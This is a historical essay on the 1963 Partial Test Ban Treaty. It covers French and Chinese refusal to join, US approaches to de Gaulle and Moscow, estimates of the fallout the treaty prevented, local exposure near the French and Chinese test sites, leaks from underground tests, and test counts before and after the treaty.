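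Soviet officials argued that the proposal was a manoeuvre to set total disarmament against the test ban. They said China had copied the programme from Soviet plans that it had recently dismissed as illusions. They added that on 1 September the Chinese government had retreated to asking only for a ban on the use of nuclear weapons, like the one on poison gas. The charge of copying came from a hostile government and does not show that Beijing was insincere. But China dropped most of the programme within about a month, which suggests that it did not expect to negotiate it.

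Sinha went further and read the proposal as a cover for building the bomb. He wrote that China had called for nuclear-free zones in Asia since 1958 to keep American weapons out of Japan and South Korea while it was still vulnerable, and that it never promised in those appeals to give up its own programme. In May 1958 Chen Yi told West German journalists that he supported a suspension of tests, and in the same month he told German correspondents that China would make atomic bombs. Sinha also cited Chen's remarks to Japanese journalists in October 1963, in which he described nuclear weapons as the mark of a first-class power and tests as necessary to China's prestige. NZPA-Reuter's *Bomb for China* quoted Chen as saying at the same meeting, "Even if China has to go without trousers, it must have modern weapons."

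These remarks support Sinha's view that the programme came first, but they also show that China was not trying to hide it. Chen misled people, or was mistaken, only about the timing. He told the Japanese journalists that a first test was several years away, but China carried it out less than a year later. Beijing had already decided to test, and the proposal was useful mainly as a way to justify the test by blaming the countries that had rejected the plan.

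## What Washington, London and Moscow tried before going ahead without them

The three governments had little hope that France or China would sign. In the weeks before the signing, Washington made France a vague offer of technical help and sounded out Moscow about stopping the Chinese bomb programme, but neither approach worked.

### Why the founders did not wait

Kennedy wanted a test ban largely to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, which he called "the greatest possible danger and hazard". Burr and Montford also quote his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, telling colleagues that the United States ran a greater risk without a treaty than with one. China was central to this worry, but even a treaty that did not restrain China could restrain the many countries further from a bomb.

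W. Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation in Moscow, told Khrushchev on 15 July that a partial ban would ease the world's fear of what fallout might do to future generations. A week later Lord Hailsham, who led the British delegation, told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that if they missed this opportunity there might not be another. He admitted that the treaty's effect on public opinion would be out of proportion to its real value. The three governments could secure these benefits without any other country.

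Khrushchev thought that newcomers mattered little militarily. Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* reports him as saying that exploding a bomb was one thing and producing weapons another, as France and Britain knew, and that only the United States and the Soviet Union had so far been able to build up real stocks. He also said that there had already been enough tests and it was hardly necessary to continue them, though France had tested far less than the Soviet Union and China had not yet tested at all.

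The Soviet draft treaty had mentioned France. Hailsham objected that France was not at the talks and that he did not see how anyone could secure its signature. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks, Khrushchev agreed to drop the reference on the understanding that France should join after the treaty was concluded. He said that French membership was not a condition for signing but that Moscow reserved its position if France stayed out. His reaction would depend partly on whether France tested underground or in the atmosphere.

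The negotiators dealt with this uncertainty mainly through the withdrawal clause. On 19 July Harriman asked for wording that would let a party leave if "any nuclear explosion has occurred in prohibited environments", according to the State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*. Under that text, a single French or Chinese atmospheric test would have allowed withdrawal. But Washington was concerned that the Soviet phrase, "extraordinary circumstances", could mean almost anything. George Ball, the under secretary of state, had warned the day before that senators would see no value in a treaty that was so easy to leave. The two sides settled on Article IV, which left each government to judge how serious an outsider's test was.

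Gromyko raised France again on 22 July. He said that if France refused to join and kept testing, the Soviet government would want to re-examine the situation and might say so in a formal statement (State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*). At a private session afterwards, Hailsham pointed out that Khrushchev had spoken of a review only if France set off an explosion. Harriman suggested adding a line to the treaty saying that the parties expected or hoped all countries would join. Gromyko doubted that it would be useful, and the final text has no such line. Gromyko called France a special case because it was a nuclear power, "although perhaps not very important one" (Harriman's *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23*).

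Kennedy and his advisers discussed both holdouts on 23 July. They decided that the United States would not withdraw merely because China announced it would not sign, but would reconsider if China seemed about to test. They also told Harriman to ask the Russians to keep quiet if de Gaulle rejected the treaty. If Moscow made a statement about France, Washington would feel obliged to make a similar one about China, according to notes to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* for that day. Each superpower had an ally, at least on paper, that was staying outside the treaty, so neither could easily use the other's ally as a reason to back out.

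### Kennedy's offer to France

Washington had first hinted at a bargain on 14 June, when it instructed Charles Bohlen, its ambassador in Paris, to tell the French foreign minister, Couve de Murville, that a test ban would have to take account of "the needs of France". Bohlen was also to say that if an agreement seemed near, Kennedy would think it essential for the three Western nuclear powers to hold close discussions first. Couve found the reference to French needs interesting. Bohlen explained, speaking only for himself, that if France gave up technical advances by joining, the United States would be prepared to discuss how it could help. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on these exchanges also mentions an invitation to de Gaulle to visit the United States.

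Macmillan agreed that France would need a special arrangement. He volunteered to handle this himself when Harriman passed through London on 12 July, as Harriman reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (1963). Macmillan also suggested a Western summit with de Gaulle and the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, but only to discuss subjects other than the test ban.

The letter Kennedy finally sent de Gaulle is sometimes dated 24 July, when he decided to send it, and sometimes 25 July, when the embassy delivered it to the Élysée Palace. Kennedy acknowledged that signing would deprive France of "one means of acquiring information relevant to nuclear weapons". He wrote that the United States would be willing to explore alternatives that might make French testing in the three banned environments unnecessary, admitting that there were political and technical problems but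 hoping they could be solved. He also appealed to de Gaulle's view of the world, writing that the split between Moscow and Beijing might lead to developments de Gaulle had long foreseen.

Kennedy did not say what help he had in mind or what he would want in return. An earlier draft had gone further and offered to explore ways in which "the necessary technical information could be made available for your program". Bohlen worried that even the later version was too vague, and that the French would resent Washington if the help turned out to be narrowly limited. Kennedy and his advisers decided not to make the wording more precise. They also cut a sentence about not dismaying the allies, because Kennedy thought mentioning them would be "a red rag to the General".

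The letter arrived on the day the negotiators initialled the treaty. Kennedy had promised discussions among the three Western powers before an agreement, but now proposed them after the text was fixed. De Gaulle rejected the treaty at his press conference four days later. Macmillan had also written to de Gaulle on 25 July, and told the House of Commons on 1 August that he had not yet received a reply (Hansard, 1963).

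Kennedy told reporters the same day that de Gaulle's press conference had been the only French response to the American and British approaches. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. May Offer Nuclear Assistance To France* describes him as hinting strongly at nuclear help if France would cooperate in NATO's nuclear defence. He also said he recognised France as a nuclear power under the US Atomic Energy Act, which allowed Washington to share information with such an ally. Only Britain had benefited from this so far. Kennedy's statement suggests that the law was no longer the main obstacle to helping France.

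In December 1962, after meeting Macmillan at Nassau in the Bahamas, Kennedy offered France the same Polaris submarine missiles that he was selling to Britain. The British placed their force under NATO, with a right to take it back when supreme national interests were at stake. De Gaulle turned the offer down in January 1963, and Kennedy's new offer carried a similar condition.

### George Ball's objections

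Ball had tried to stop the offer before it went out. In the twelve-page *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22*, he asked whether Washington should make an offer at all, on what conditions and when. David Bruce, the ambassador in London, made a similar case in a telegram the same day.

Ball began with the arguments for giving France weapons technology. De Gaulle would sign only if he got the technology he would otherwise gain from tests, and if he kept testing, Moscow would have an excuse to leave the treaty. It was unfair to stop France from perfecting its weapons after helping Britain with its own. Khrushchev already treated France as a nuclear power, so he could hardly complain. Kennedy had already shown that he was willing to help France by making the Nassau offer. Ball thought these arguments had weight but that the dangers outweighed them.

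He first disputed that French tests would make the treaty collapse. Khrushchev seemed to want the treaty to keep the bomb from China and West Germany and to rally opinion against Beijing, and a French test would not defeat either purpose. Moscow would also struggle to persuade anyone that a French explosion jeopardised its supreme interests. If most of the world had signed by then, public anger would fall on France. If he was right, Washington was preparing to make concessions for a French signature that the treaty did not need.

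This judgment was risky, since Gromyko warned the Western negotiators on the same day that Moscow might reconsider. It proved correct when France resumed atmospheric testing in 1966 and the Soviet Union stayed in the treaty.

Ball thought Moscow would react much worse to American help for France than to French tests. He expected Moscow to accuse Washington of bad faith, and China to press the Soviet Union for the same help France was getting. If the treaty was meant to frustrate China's nuclear ambitions, he wrote, "we would seem to be running the wrong way with the ball."

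Moscow probably would not have given in to Chinese pressure. It had already cut off its aid to the Chinese programme, and the Soviet and Chinese parties were quarrelling in public. But American help for France would have made the Soviet refusal harder to defend, especially to the communist parties whose support both sides wanted. Ball also expected Beijing to tell the rest of the world that white Western nations shared the bomb only with one another. He thought the offer could do this damage even if de Gaulle turned it down.

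Ball considered West Germany the most serious danger. Washington was about to ask it to sign a treaty that he thought would condemn it to permanent non-nuclear status. If the United States helped France at the same time, it would be supporting de Gaulle's ambition for a privileged place in Europe. Ball believed the years between the world wars had shown that Germans could become dangerous when they were isolated and had a grievance. Adenauer was due to leave office in October, which made the timing worse. Ball also expected the help to grow beyond replacing a few tests into a relationship like the one with Britain.

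Other allies would conclude that de Gaulle had chosen the right tactics, that the United States gave in to blackmail, and that the best way to deal with the "Anglo-Saxons" was "to be beastly to them". Governments in poorer countries would think it hypocritical for the United States to sponsor a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons while helping a former colonial power build them.

Finally, Ball argued that the French force was against American interests anyway. De Gaulle admitted that he did not need it to supplement the American force, and wanted it for occasions when French and American policy differed. Ball also argued that delay and rising costs would put pressure on de Gaulle to cooperate, and that if a Labour government in Britain phased out the British deterrent, other countries would feel less need for their own.

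Ball's forecasts about pressure were much worse than his forecast about Moscow. He expected de Gaulle to find it increasingly hard to hold out as African and European governments signed, but France never signed. Labour won the British election of 1964 but kept the Polaris submarines. These errors weaken his case for waiting, but the objections about China, West Germany and rewarding refusal do not depend on them.

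Ball preferred to tell de Gaulle only what was happening in Moscow, without mentioning technology. If Kennedy insisted on an offer, Ball wanted him to state from the start that France must commit its force to NATO at least as firmly as Britain had. Adenauer and the other allies would have to hear of that condition at once, and Washington could not tell them without also telling de Gaulle. Ball thought an ambiguous letter might soften de Gaulle's language on 29 July but would bring a more violent attack once he learned the terms, so it would be better for him to reject a clear offer outright.

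Kennedy sent the ambiguous letter anyway, but he kept the NATO condition. In July Ball had called de Gaulle's likely answer a matter of speculation, depending largely on the conditions. Three days after the signing, in a paper headed "A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle" (*Memorandum from Under Secretary of State George W. Ball to President Kennedy*, 1963), he suggested that de Gaulle would accept help only without political conditions, and that such help would endanger American interests in Europe and NATO.

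The NATO condition, which would have made the offer tolerable to West Germany, made it unacceptable to de Gaulle, because he wanted the bomb so that he would not depend on the alliance. Washington therefore probably could not have won France over in 1963 on terms it was willing to offer. An unconditional offer might have tempted de Gaulle more, since it would have removed the main disadvantage of signing. But he also objected to the superpowers settling matters between themselves, and even weapons data with no conditions attached would not have answered that objection.

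### Probing Moscow about China

Kennedy was more worried about the Chinese bomb than the French one. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s" (Burr and Richelson, 2000, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*). He had raised the subject with Khrushchev at their Vienna summit in June 1961 and found him uninterested. In a January 1963 letter published by the National Security Archive, Harriman told Kennedy that working with Moscow might "compel China to stop nuclear development".

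Kennedy therefore instructed Harriman to find out in Moscow whether the Soviet Union would consider joint action against the Chinese programme. Macmillan agreed that Harriman should raise such a sensitive subject with Khrushchev alone, but Harriman brought it up on 15 July with Hailsham and others present. When Harriman asked about the People's Republic, Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where it was and suggested that Harriman go to Peking, if he could get a visa. Harriman later asked what would happen when China exploded its bomb. Khrushchev said it was not useful to discuss what might happen somewhere, and that his Chinese friends would surely come to see that the Soviet position was more realistic. He also argued that China would be "more restrained" once it had nuclear weapons.

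Harriman kept trying with both Khrushchev and Gromyko, but on 18 July he reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that he had made no progress. He had also used talks on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons to "hammer away at China", but he now proposed to play that subject down. The Soviets were not interested, and if he persisted they would probably bring up American weapons in Europe and the multilateral force, a planned NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships.

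Khrushchev was avoiding joint action, but in September Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, concluded that the Soviet leadership was clearly against a Chinese bomb (*Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, 1963). At a Polish embassy reception on 22 July, Gromyko's wife had told the American ambassador that Moscow had to have the treaty so that when the Chinese set off their first explosion, "we will have a basis on which to call them to account". The remark reached Kennedy two days later, according to a note to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* of 24 July. But open cooperation with Washington against China would have proved Beijing's charge that Khrushchev was siding with the imperialists, at a time when he was competing with Mao for the loyalty of other communist parties.

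Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China. If nearly every country signed, China would stand almost alone on an issue that mattered greatly to poorer countries. Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of the Soviet party newspaper *Pravda*, had told Harriman in 1962 that world opinion would force China to join once the superpowers agreed. When Harriman now said he doubted this, Zhukov replied that "all 130 countries" should sign and that pressure from Africa in particular would then be very great.

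Harriman thought this also explained why Moscow cared so much about France, because China would not be isolated if a Western power stayed out too. He called his theory too nebulous to guide the negotiations, but it fits what Zhukov and Gromyko's wife said. It would also mean that de Gaulle's refusal was useful to Beijing, although France and China refused for different reasons.

The pressure did not work, and China tested its bomb the following year. Harriman had been right about world opinion.

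Washington also considered force. William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency, said in 1964 that Kennedy used to think out loud about sending an anonymous plane to destroy China's nuclear plants. Foster also claimed that Kennedy would have given up the multilateral force to get Soviet help against China. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later dismissed such conversations as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Burr and Richelson disagree, citing contingency plans for air attacks and discussions with the Taipei government about a commando raid. These plans show that officials took the idea seriously, but they don't show that Kennedy had decided to act. In late 1963 a State Department analyst, Robert Johnson, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not greatly threaten American interests and that attacking without Moscow would do heavy political damage. Moscow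 was still unresponsive in 1964, and the Johnson administration let the Chinese test go ahead.

### The price of one signature and the demands of others

In the American approaches to both France and Moscow, a concession big enough to bring in one country could have made the treaty less attractive to another. Concessions to France would have given China a new grievance against the Soviet Union and West Germany one against the United States. Giving up the multilateral force to get Soviet help against China would also have upset West Germany, since Washington had proposed the force partly to satisfy Germans who disliked exclusive American control of NATO's nuclear weapons. West Germany had no nuclear weapons and was not refusing to sign, but its signature was one of those Moscow most wanted.

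Kennedy could have brought the French into the discussions in June, when he first mentioned their needs and before there was a text. De Gaulle would probably still have refused, but he would have had less reason to complain that the arrangement was made without consulting him.

Washington could also have offered France help with underground tests, which the treaty still allowed, instead of weapons data. American engineers could have helped drill shafts and measure the explosions. Kennedy's phrase about alternatives was broad enough to cover this, but neither he nor Bohlen said so explicitly, and Ball treated the offer as one of weapons technology. Washington did not help France with its tests until the 1970s. The West Germans might have resented such help less than a transfer of bomb designs, though it would still have advanced a French force that Ball thought the United States should not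 want.

The founders might have let France carry out a fixed number of atmospheric tests and then join. That would have met France's need to test its submarine missile warheads, but China could have demanded the same exemption, and India or West Germany could have asked why they had none. The officials advising Kennedy that July do not seem to have considered this option.

Washington made no direct offer to China. On 24 July the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, called it "of highest importance" that China should join, but the United States did not recognise the Chinese government, and Harriman tried to reach it only through Moscow, which was falling out with Beijing. The American approach on no first use came in 1966, after China had the bomb.

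## How much fallout the treaty prevented

The treaty's founders went ahead without France and China because they expected it to achieve most of its aims anyway. They were largely right about worldwide fallout. French and Chinese tests after 1963 released about 7 per cent of all the explosive energy that nuclear weapons have put into the atmosphere, and about 11 per cent of the fission debris that spread around the world. But people living near the French and Chinese test sites gained little from the treaty, and the evidence on how much radiation they received is thin or disputed.

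### Yield and debris by country

The yields below come from *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, an annex to UNSCEAR's *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2000). UNSCEAR compiled the annex after the American, Soviet, British and French governments had published lists of their tests. The committee issued a corrigendum to it in May 2016, so the proportions matter more than the last digits.

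| State | Atmospheric yield before the treaty (megatons) | Atmospheric yield after the treaty (megatons) | Fission debris spread worldwide, all years (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 247.3 | 0 | 85.1 |
| United States | 153.8 | 0 | 53.2 |
| Britain | 8.1 | 0 | 4.2 |
| France | 0.1 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| China | 0 | 20.7 | 12.1 |
| All | 409.3 | 30.8 | 160.5 |

After the treaty, France exploded 10.1 megatons and China 20.7, together 7 per cent of the 440 megatons exploded in all. But strontium and caesium come from fission, and the two countries' share of fission energy was higher, at 18.3 of 189 megatons, or nearly 10 per cent. Fission produced about 59 per cent of the energy in China's tests, compared with only 3 per cent in the 50-megaton Soviet explosion.

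The share rises again, to 11 per cent, if only debris that travelled round the world is counted. The United States fired many of its biggest bombs on the ground or on barges, and about a third of the fission debris from its tests came down within a few thousand kilometres. France and China fired most of theirs in the air, so nearly all of the debris spread more widely. The share is lower for carbon-14, which forms mainly in thermonuclear explosions and lasts for thousands of years, because France and China accounted for about 5 per cent of the fusion energy released in atmospheric tests.

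### The average dose

Sieverts measure radiation dose, allowing for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. UNSCEAR estimates that fallout gave the average person in the world 0.11 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) in 1963, the worst year. That was about 5 per cent of the yearly dose from natural sources such as rocks and cosmic rays. The average was 0.13 millisieverts in the northern hemisphere, where governments carried out most of the tests. The southern hemisphere peaked at 0.06 in 1962. By the 1990s the world average had fallen below 0.006.

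Fallout peaked in 1963, the year of the treaty, because debris in the stratosphere takes months or years to come down. The last Soviet atmospheric test took place on 25 December 1962, and no country tested in the atmosphere in 1963. The treaty therefore stopped its founders from starting a new series of tests, rather than interrupting one already under way.

After the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain voluntarily suspended testing in late 1958, the strontium-90 reaching the ground quickly fell, from 46 petabecquerels in 1959 to 16 in 1960. (A petabecquerel is a million billion radioactive decays per second.) The pause lasted less than three years, and after testing resumed, the amount rose to 63 petabecquerels in 1962 and 108 in 1963.

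After the treaty, annual strontium fallout dropped to 10 petabecquerels in 1967 and then stopped declining. It was 11 in 1968 and more than 12 in both 1970 and 1971, because debris from French and Chinese megaton tests was replacing what was left of the Soviet and American debris. From 1968 most of the new strontium in the northern hemisphere came from China, while in the southern hemisphere most of it came from France until 1976. Strontium already on the ground decays by a little over 2 per cent a year, and the new fallout almost exactly made up for this, so the world's total deposit stayed at about 457 petabecquerels from 1966 to 1971 instead of shrinking.

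UNSCEAR estimates the total dose from atmospheric testing, including doses that people not yet born will receive, at 3.5 millisieverts per person, roughly a year and a half of natural radiation. The CDC, the American public-health agency, estimated that the average American received about 0.7 millisieverts between 1953 and 2000 from Soviet tests and from American and British tests in the Pacific. The dose varied across the country mainly with rainfall, since rain brought down most of the debris.

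Even small doses can cause many deaths when very large numbers of people receive them. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 study by the National Cancer Institute and the CDC, which tentatively concluded that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Such estimates multiply a tiny added risk by a huge population, so nobody can identify the individual deaths. Scientists also still disagree about the effect of low doses.

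### What the founders would have added

How much fallout the treaty prevented depends on what its founders would have done without it. The simplest assumption is that they would have kept testing at their average rate for 1961 and 1962, when they exploded 86.5 and 170.4 megatons, or about 128 megatons a year. Over the 17 years from 1964 to 1980, when China stopped testing in the atmosphere, this comes to nearly 2,200 megatons, about five times the combined yield of all atmospheric tests ever conducted.

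That is far too high. The two years followed a pause of nearly three years, during which designers had built up a backlog of weapons to test. Fifteen explosions of four megatons or more, thirteen of them Soviet, account for about 200 of the 257 megatons. Neither superpower had much reason to repeat such tests every year once it knew the designs worked.

The years 1951 to 1958 are a better guide because they include both quiet and heavy years. Tests in that period averaged 19 megatons a year, and at that rate they would have added about 320 megatons by 1980.

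A more cautious assumption is that the founders would have exploded in the open air only what they exploded underground. UNSCEAR puts the yield of all underground tests worldwide up to 1992 at 90 megatons. That total includes tests before 1964 and after 1980, as well as French and Chinese tests, so it is an upper limit under this assumption. The assumption itself is probably too low, because designers limited the yield of many underground tests to contain the debris.

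| Assumption about the founders, 1964–1980 | Added yield (megatons) | French and Chinese yield as a share of it | Added dose per person, all time (millisieverts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire in the open air what they fired underground | at most 90 | at least a third | at most 0.7 |
| Keep to the average of 1951–58 | about 320 | about 10 per cent | about 2.6 |
| Keep to the average of 1961–62 | about 2,200 | about 1.4 per cent | about 17 |

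The last column scales the 3.5 millisieverts in proportion to yield, which is crude because it ignores the fission share and where the bombs exploded. On the same basis, the French and Chinese tests added about 0.25 millisieverts, or up to 0.4 when scaled by fission debris instead.

Even in the cautious case, the treaty prevented up to about three times as much fallout as France and China produced. The treaty may not deserve all the credit, because the superpowers might have moved more of their testing underground without it. The United States was already testing underground before 1963, and public anger about fallout had helped bring about the 1958 pause in testing. But both superpowers resumed atmospheric tests in 1961–62 despite that anger, which suggests that they would not have moved all of their testing underground.

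Worldwide fallout is the sum of what each state adds, so any state's restraint reduces the total by the amount that state would have added. France and China could therefore reduce the treaty's benefit but not cancel it.

### Why the average misleads

A world average is a poor guide to the doses people received downwind. The American "Bravo" test of 1954 gave the 67 people on Rongelap atoll an average external dose of 1.9 sieverts, more than 17,000 times the world average in the worst year. Infants there received an average of 52 grays to the thyroid, the gland that takes up radioactive iodine. (A gray measures the energy that tissue absorbs.) Yet the doses to everyone on Rongelap and the two neighbouring groups of exposed islanders, about 250 people, add up to only 160 person-sieverts. That barely affects the world total of about 350,000 person-sieverts, which is the worst-year average of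 0.11 millisieverts multiplied by the 3.2 billion people alive in 1963.

The treaty most helped people living near its founders' own test sites. The Soviet Union had exploded 30 devices on the ground at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. UNSCEAR reports estimated doses of about 2 sieverts for people in one district of the neighbouring Altai region after the first Soviet test in 1949, and a combined dose of 42,000 person-sieverts for the whole region. It advises caution because estimates based on measurements differ markedly from those based on models. Ending the surface tests was still a large gain for anyone living there, but people in Polynesia and Xinjiang got no comparable protection.

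### French Polynesia

The inhabited atoll nearest the French test site was Tureia, which lay 120 kilometres to the north and had 140 people. About 5,000 people lived within 1,000 kilometres. Tahiti, where most Polynesians live, is 1,200 kilometres to the north-west. The wind usually carried debris east over empty ocean, but eddies sometimes brought it back towards the islands within a few days.

French scientists, whose results UNSCEAR reproduces, identified five tests after which fallout reached people in the region more directly. They estimated that the most exposed people received between 1 and 5 millisieverts in the year after each test. The combined local dose was 70 person-sieverts. One of the five, on 17 July 1974, was among the smaller tests at 4 kilotons, but it exposed people on Tahiti because rain washed debris out of the cloud there.

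Fresh milk is usually the quickest route for radioactive iodine into children's bodies. Tahiti produced only about a fifth of the milk it needed and people drank little of it, which kept this part of the dose down. By 1982 the annual dose in the region was between 0.003 and 0.033 millisieverts, mostly from caesium left by testing worldwide. An international team that examined the two test atolls between 1996 and 1998 found the remaining contamination negligible on the whole. These later findings cover what was left in the ground and the lagoons and do not show how large a dose people received during the tests.

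UNSCEAR probably understates the local debris from the French tests in Polynesia. It notes that crews hung most of the bombs under balloons at 220 to 500 metres, which limited local fallout. But by its own rule, a bomb at 500 metres counts as an airburst only up to about 250 kilotons. Nine of the balloon tests were larger, and the 2.6-megaton Canopus test would have needed a height of nearly 1,300 metres to qualify. UNSCEAR still assigns no local debris to any of the nine, and attributes all the local debris it records for Polynesia to four barge tests in 1966 and 1967. Unless the crews raised the biggest bombs much higher than the rest, some of the debris that UNSCEAR treats as worldwide fell in the region, though much of it would have landed in the sea.

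The official doses are also in dispute. In *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests in Polynesia* (2022), Sébastien Philippe, Sonya Schoenberger and Nabil Ahmed used declassified French documents and simulated the movement of the clouds. They concluded that official estimates for several tests were too low, and that about 110,000 people, nine-tenths of the population at the time, could have received more than 1 millisievert in a year. If all of them did, their combined dose was at least 110 person-sieverts, well above the 70 in the French figures.

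The difference matters because 1 millisievert a year is a legal threshold for compensation. Under a French law of January 2010, people who were near the test sites during the relevant years and later developed a listed cancer can claim compensation. At first, officials could refuse a claim if they judged the risk from the tests negligible, and they refused nearly all claims. Parliament removed that ground in 2017, but at the end of 2018 it allowed refusal when the claimant's dose had stayed below 1 millisievert a year. Since the official maximum doses start at about that level, even a modest upward correction could put whole island populations above the threshold. In June 2025, a National Assembly inquiry recommended abolishing it.

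With a threshold of this kind, each claim depends on the person's dose, which for most people nobody measured at the time. France carried out the tests and also produced most of the records needed to reconstruct those doses. Its figures may still be right, but this is a good reason to want estimates from people outside the French nuclear establishment.

### Around Lop Nor

Much less is known about western China, where, according to UNSCEAR, only limited information is available on local fallout from the Chinese tests. Chinese crews followed the clouds with balloons and measured radiation from aircraft and on the ground up to 800 kilometres downwind. The published external doses are for cities and towns in Gansu province, 400 to 800 kilometres from the test site, and range from 0.02 to 0.11 millisieverts. Three tests accounted for more than 90 percent of the total.

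The calculation assumes that people spent 80 per cent of their time in buildings that blocked four-fifths of the radiation. This reduces the dose to 36 per cent of what someone outdoors all day would receive. A herder who lived mostly in the open could have received nearly three times the published dose at the same distance.

Researchers who sampled soil between 1987 and 1992 reached much higher estimates, with people in north-western Gansu receiving between 1.5 and 10 millisieverts over time from caesium-137 alone. The two results measure different things, and the soil would also have held caesium from Soviet and American tests, because worldwide fallout was heaviest at about this latitude. These differences probably explain some of the gap, but it is hard to say how much.

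The bigger problem is that both sets of figures are for Gansu, the province east of Xinjiang. UNSCEAR gives no dose for anyone living within 400 kilometres of the explosions, where exposure would normally be highest. Six of the Chinese tests were on the ground, and one of them, a 300-kiloton explosion in December 1966, produced about two-thirds of the local debris UNSCEAR attributes to the Chinese programme. A study of the doses people received in the nearest settlements after that test would be more useful than any average for Gansu.

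IPPNW (2024), an international federation of physicians that campaigns on the issue, lists the Uighur region (Xinjiang) among test areas where residents "were often evacuated late or not at all" and were not told what the tests could do to them. This is plausible given how other governments treated people near their sites, but the statement covers several continents and gives no dates or numbers for Xinjiang, so it cannot show how many people were harmed there. The low doses published for Gansu do not show that people in Xinjiang were safe.

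### Leaks from underground tests

The treaty's founders kept releasing radioactive material after they moved their tests underground, because some of the tests vented gas and particles. UNSCEAR cites a count of 32 underground tests in Nevada that contaminated land outside the test site. It has no complete worldwide list of leaks and no estimate of how much material they released, so nobody can accurately subtract these releases from the fallout the treaty prevented.

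The negotiators in Moscow never seriously discussed the meaning of the treaty's ban on sending debris across a border. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that the Soviet government thought the ban covered only particles, while Washington thought it also covered gases.

The disagreement began to matter in practice on 15 January 1965, when a Soviet test released debris that the US Air Force collected in the Far East. Dean Rusk raised it with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and said it might have been an accident. Dobrynin replied that no debris could have crossed the border. The United States responded in a note that its measurements proved otherwise and asked for more information about the test.

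In April 1966 an American test called Pin Stripe opened a crack in the ground, and a cloud of radioactive gas drifted towards the Midwest. Officials temporarily took a herd of dairy cows in Nevada off pasture and checked people's thyroids, and the US Atomic Energy Commission said there was no risk to health. That October a Soviet test of about 1.2 megatons caused a much bigger leak than usual. Another followed in December. The United States proposed talks to settle what the treaty meant, but the Soviet Union asked it to stop raising such incidents because others could use them to undermine the treaty.

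The worst American leak was Baneberry, on 18 December 1970. Its cloud of particles and gas rose to about 8,000 feet. The test controller's mistake delayed the warning, and radiation reached a camp where hundreds of people were working. Canadian instruments detected particles from the test across the border, a spread that the treaty forbade under either government's reading. The United States stopped testing underground for six months while engineers worked on better containment.

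When Dobrynin complained about Baneberry, an American official handed him a note about Soviet leaks in the same month. Usually the two governments protested in private, the Soviet side denied everything, and neither published the exchange. In December 1971 a State Department official, Holsey Handyside, told a British diplomat that there had been six Soviet leaks in the past year. He said Washington wanted to remind Moscow that keeping to the "gentlemen's agreement against publicizing venting incidents" served both countries. The editors at the Archive think he may have meant a habit that had grown up since the mid-1960s rather than an explicit deal.

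Washington protested because it wanted a record to show Congress and hoped that Moscow would contain its tests better. Handyside also said that the protests were meant to reduce opposition to "all nuclear testing". More public leaks would have strengthened that opposition, so by defending the treaty Washington was also protecting the tests it allowed.

American containment improved after Baneberry, but Soviet leaks continued. Two large Soviet tests in the autumn of 1973 released a great deal of gas, and one produced the highest level American instruments had detected since October 1966. The State Department's intelligence bureau wanted a strong message, but the deputy secretary of state, Kenneth Rush, approved only a routine protest. A Soviet diplomat had already complained that Washington kept mentioning "small events".

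The silence also affected the argument with China. The United States complained to Beijing about fallout in 1976 and again in October 1980, when it said that a Chinese test had created "health and safety" risks for air traffic over the Pacific. The founders' accidental leaks were not comparable in scale to China's open-air tests. But Washington was objecting to Chinese radiation crossing borders while keeping quiet about radiation that its own and Soviet tests had sent across them. The US government did not acknowledge its secret protests to Moscow until May 1986, after the Chernobyl accident.

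## Whether the treaty slowed the arms race or the spread of weapons

Besides reducing fallout, the treaty's founders hoped to slow their own arms race and keep new countries from getting the bomb. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, because testing continued underground. Its effect on the spread of weapons is harder to judge, since few countries were trying to build a bomb in the first place.

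### Test counts before and after

Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* updates SIPRI's table of tests. The counts below come from its yearly figures and leave out 1963, the year of the treaty. The open-air columns include seven underwater tests, all before the treaty.

| State | 1953–62, open air | 1953–62, underground | 1964–73, open air | 1964–73, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 180 | 88 | 0 | 389 |
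| Soviet Union | 216 | 2 | 0 | 174 |
| Britain | 20 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| France | 4 | 2 | 37 | 8 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| All | 420 | 94 | 51 | 575 |

The three founders carried out 508 tests in the decade before the treaty and 566 in the decade after it. This comparison is slightly biased against the treaty, because the founders suspended testing for nearly three of the earlier years. While they were testing, they averaged about 71 tests a year before the treaty and 57 after it. But 362 of the 508 came in 1958, 1961 and 1962, when governments were rushing to test before the suspension or making up for it afterwards. From 1953 to 1957 the founders averaged only 29 tests a year, about half the rate after the treaty.

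The American test total rose by 45 per cent, while the Soviet total fell by a fifth. The Soviet Union had to start underground testing almost from nothing, but it still averaged 17 tests a year in the decade after the treaty.

These numbers measure testing, which is only part of an arms race. The treaty did not limit stockpiles, as the French and Chinese governments had complained.

### How underground testing became routine

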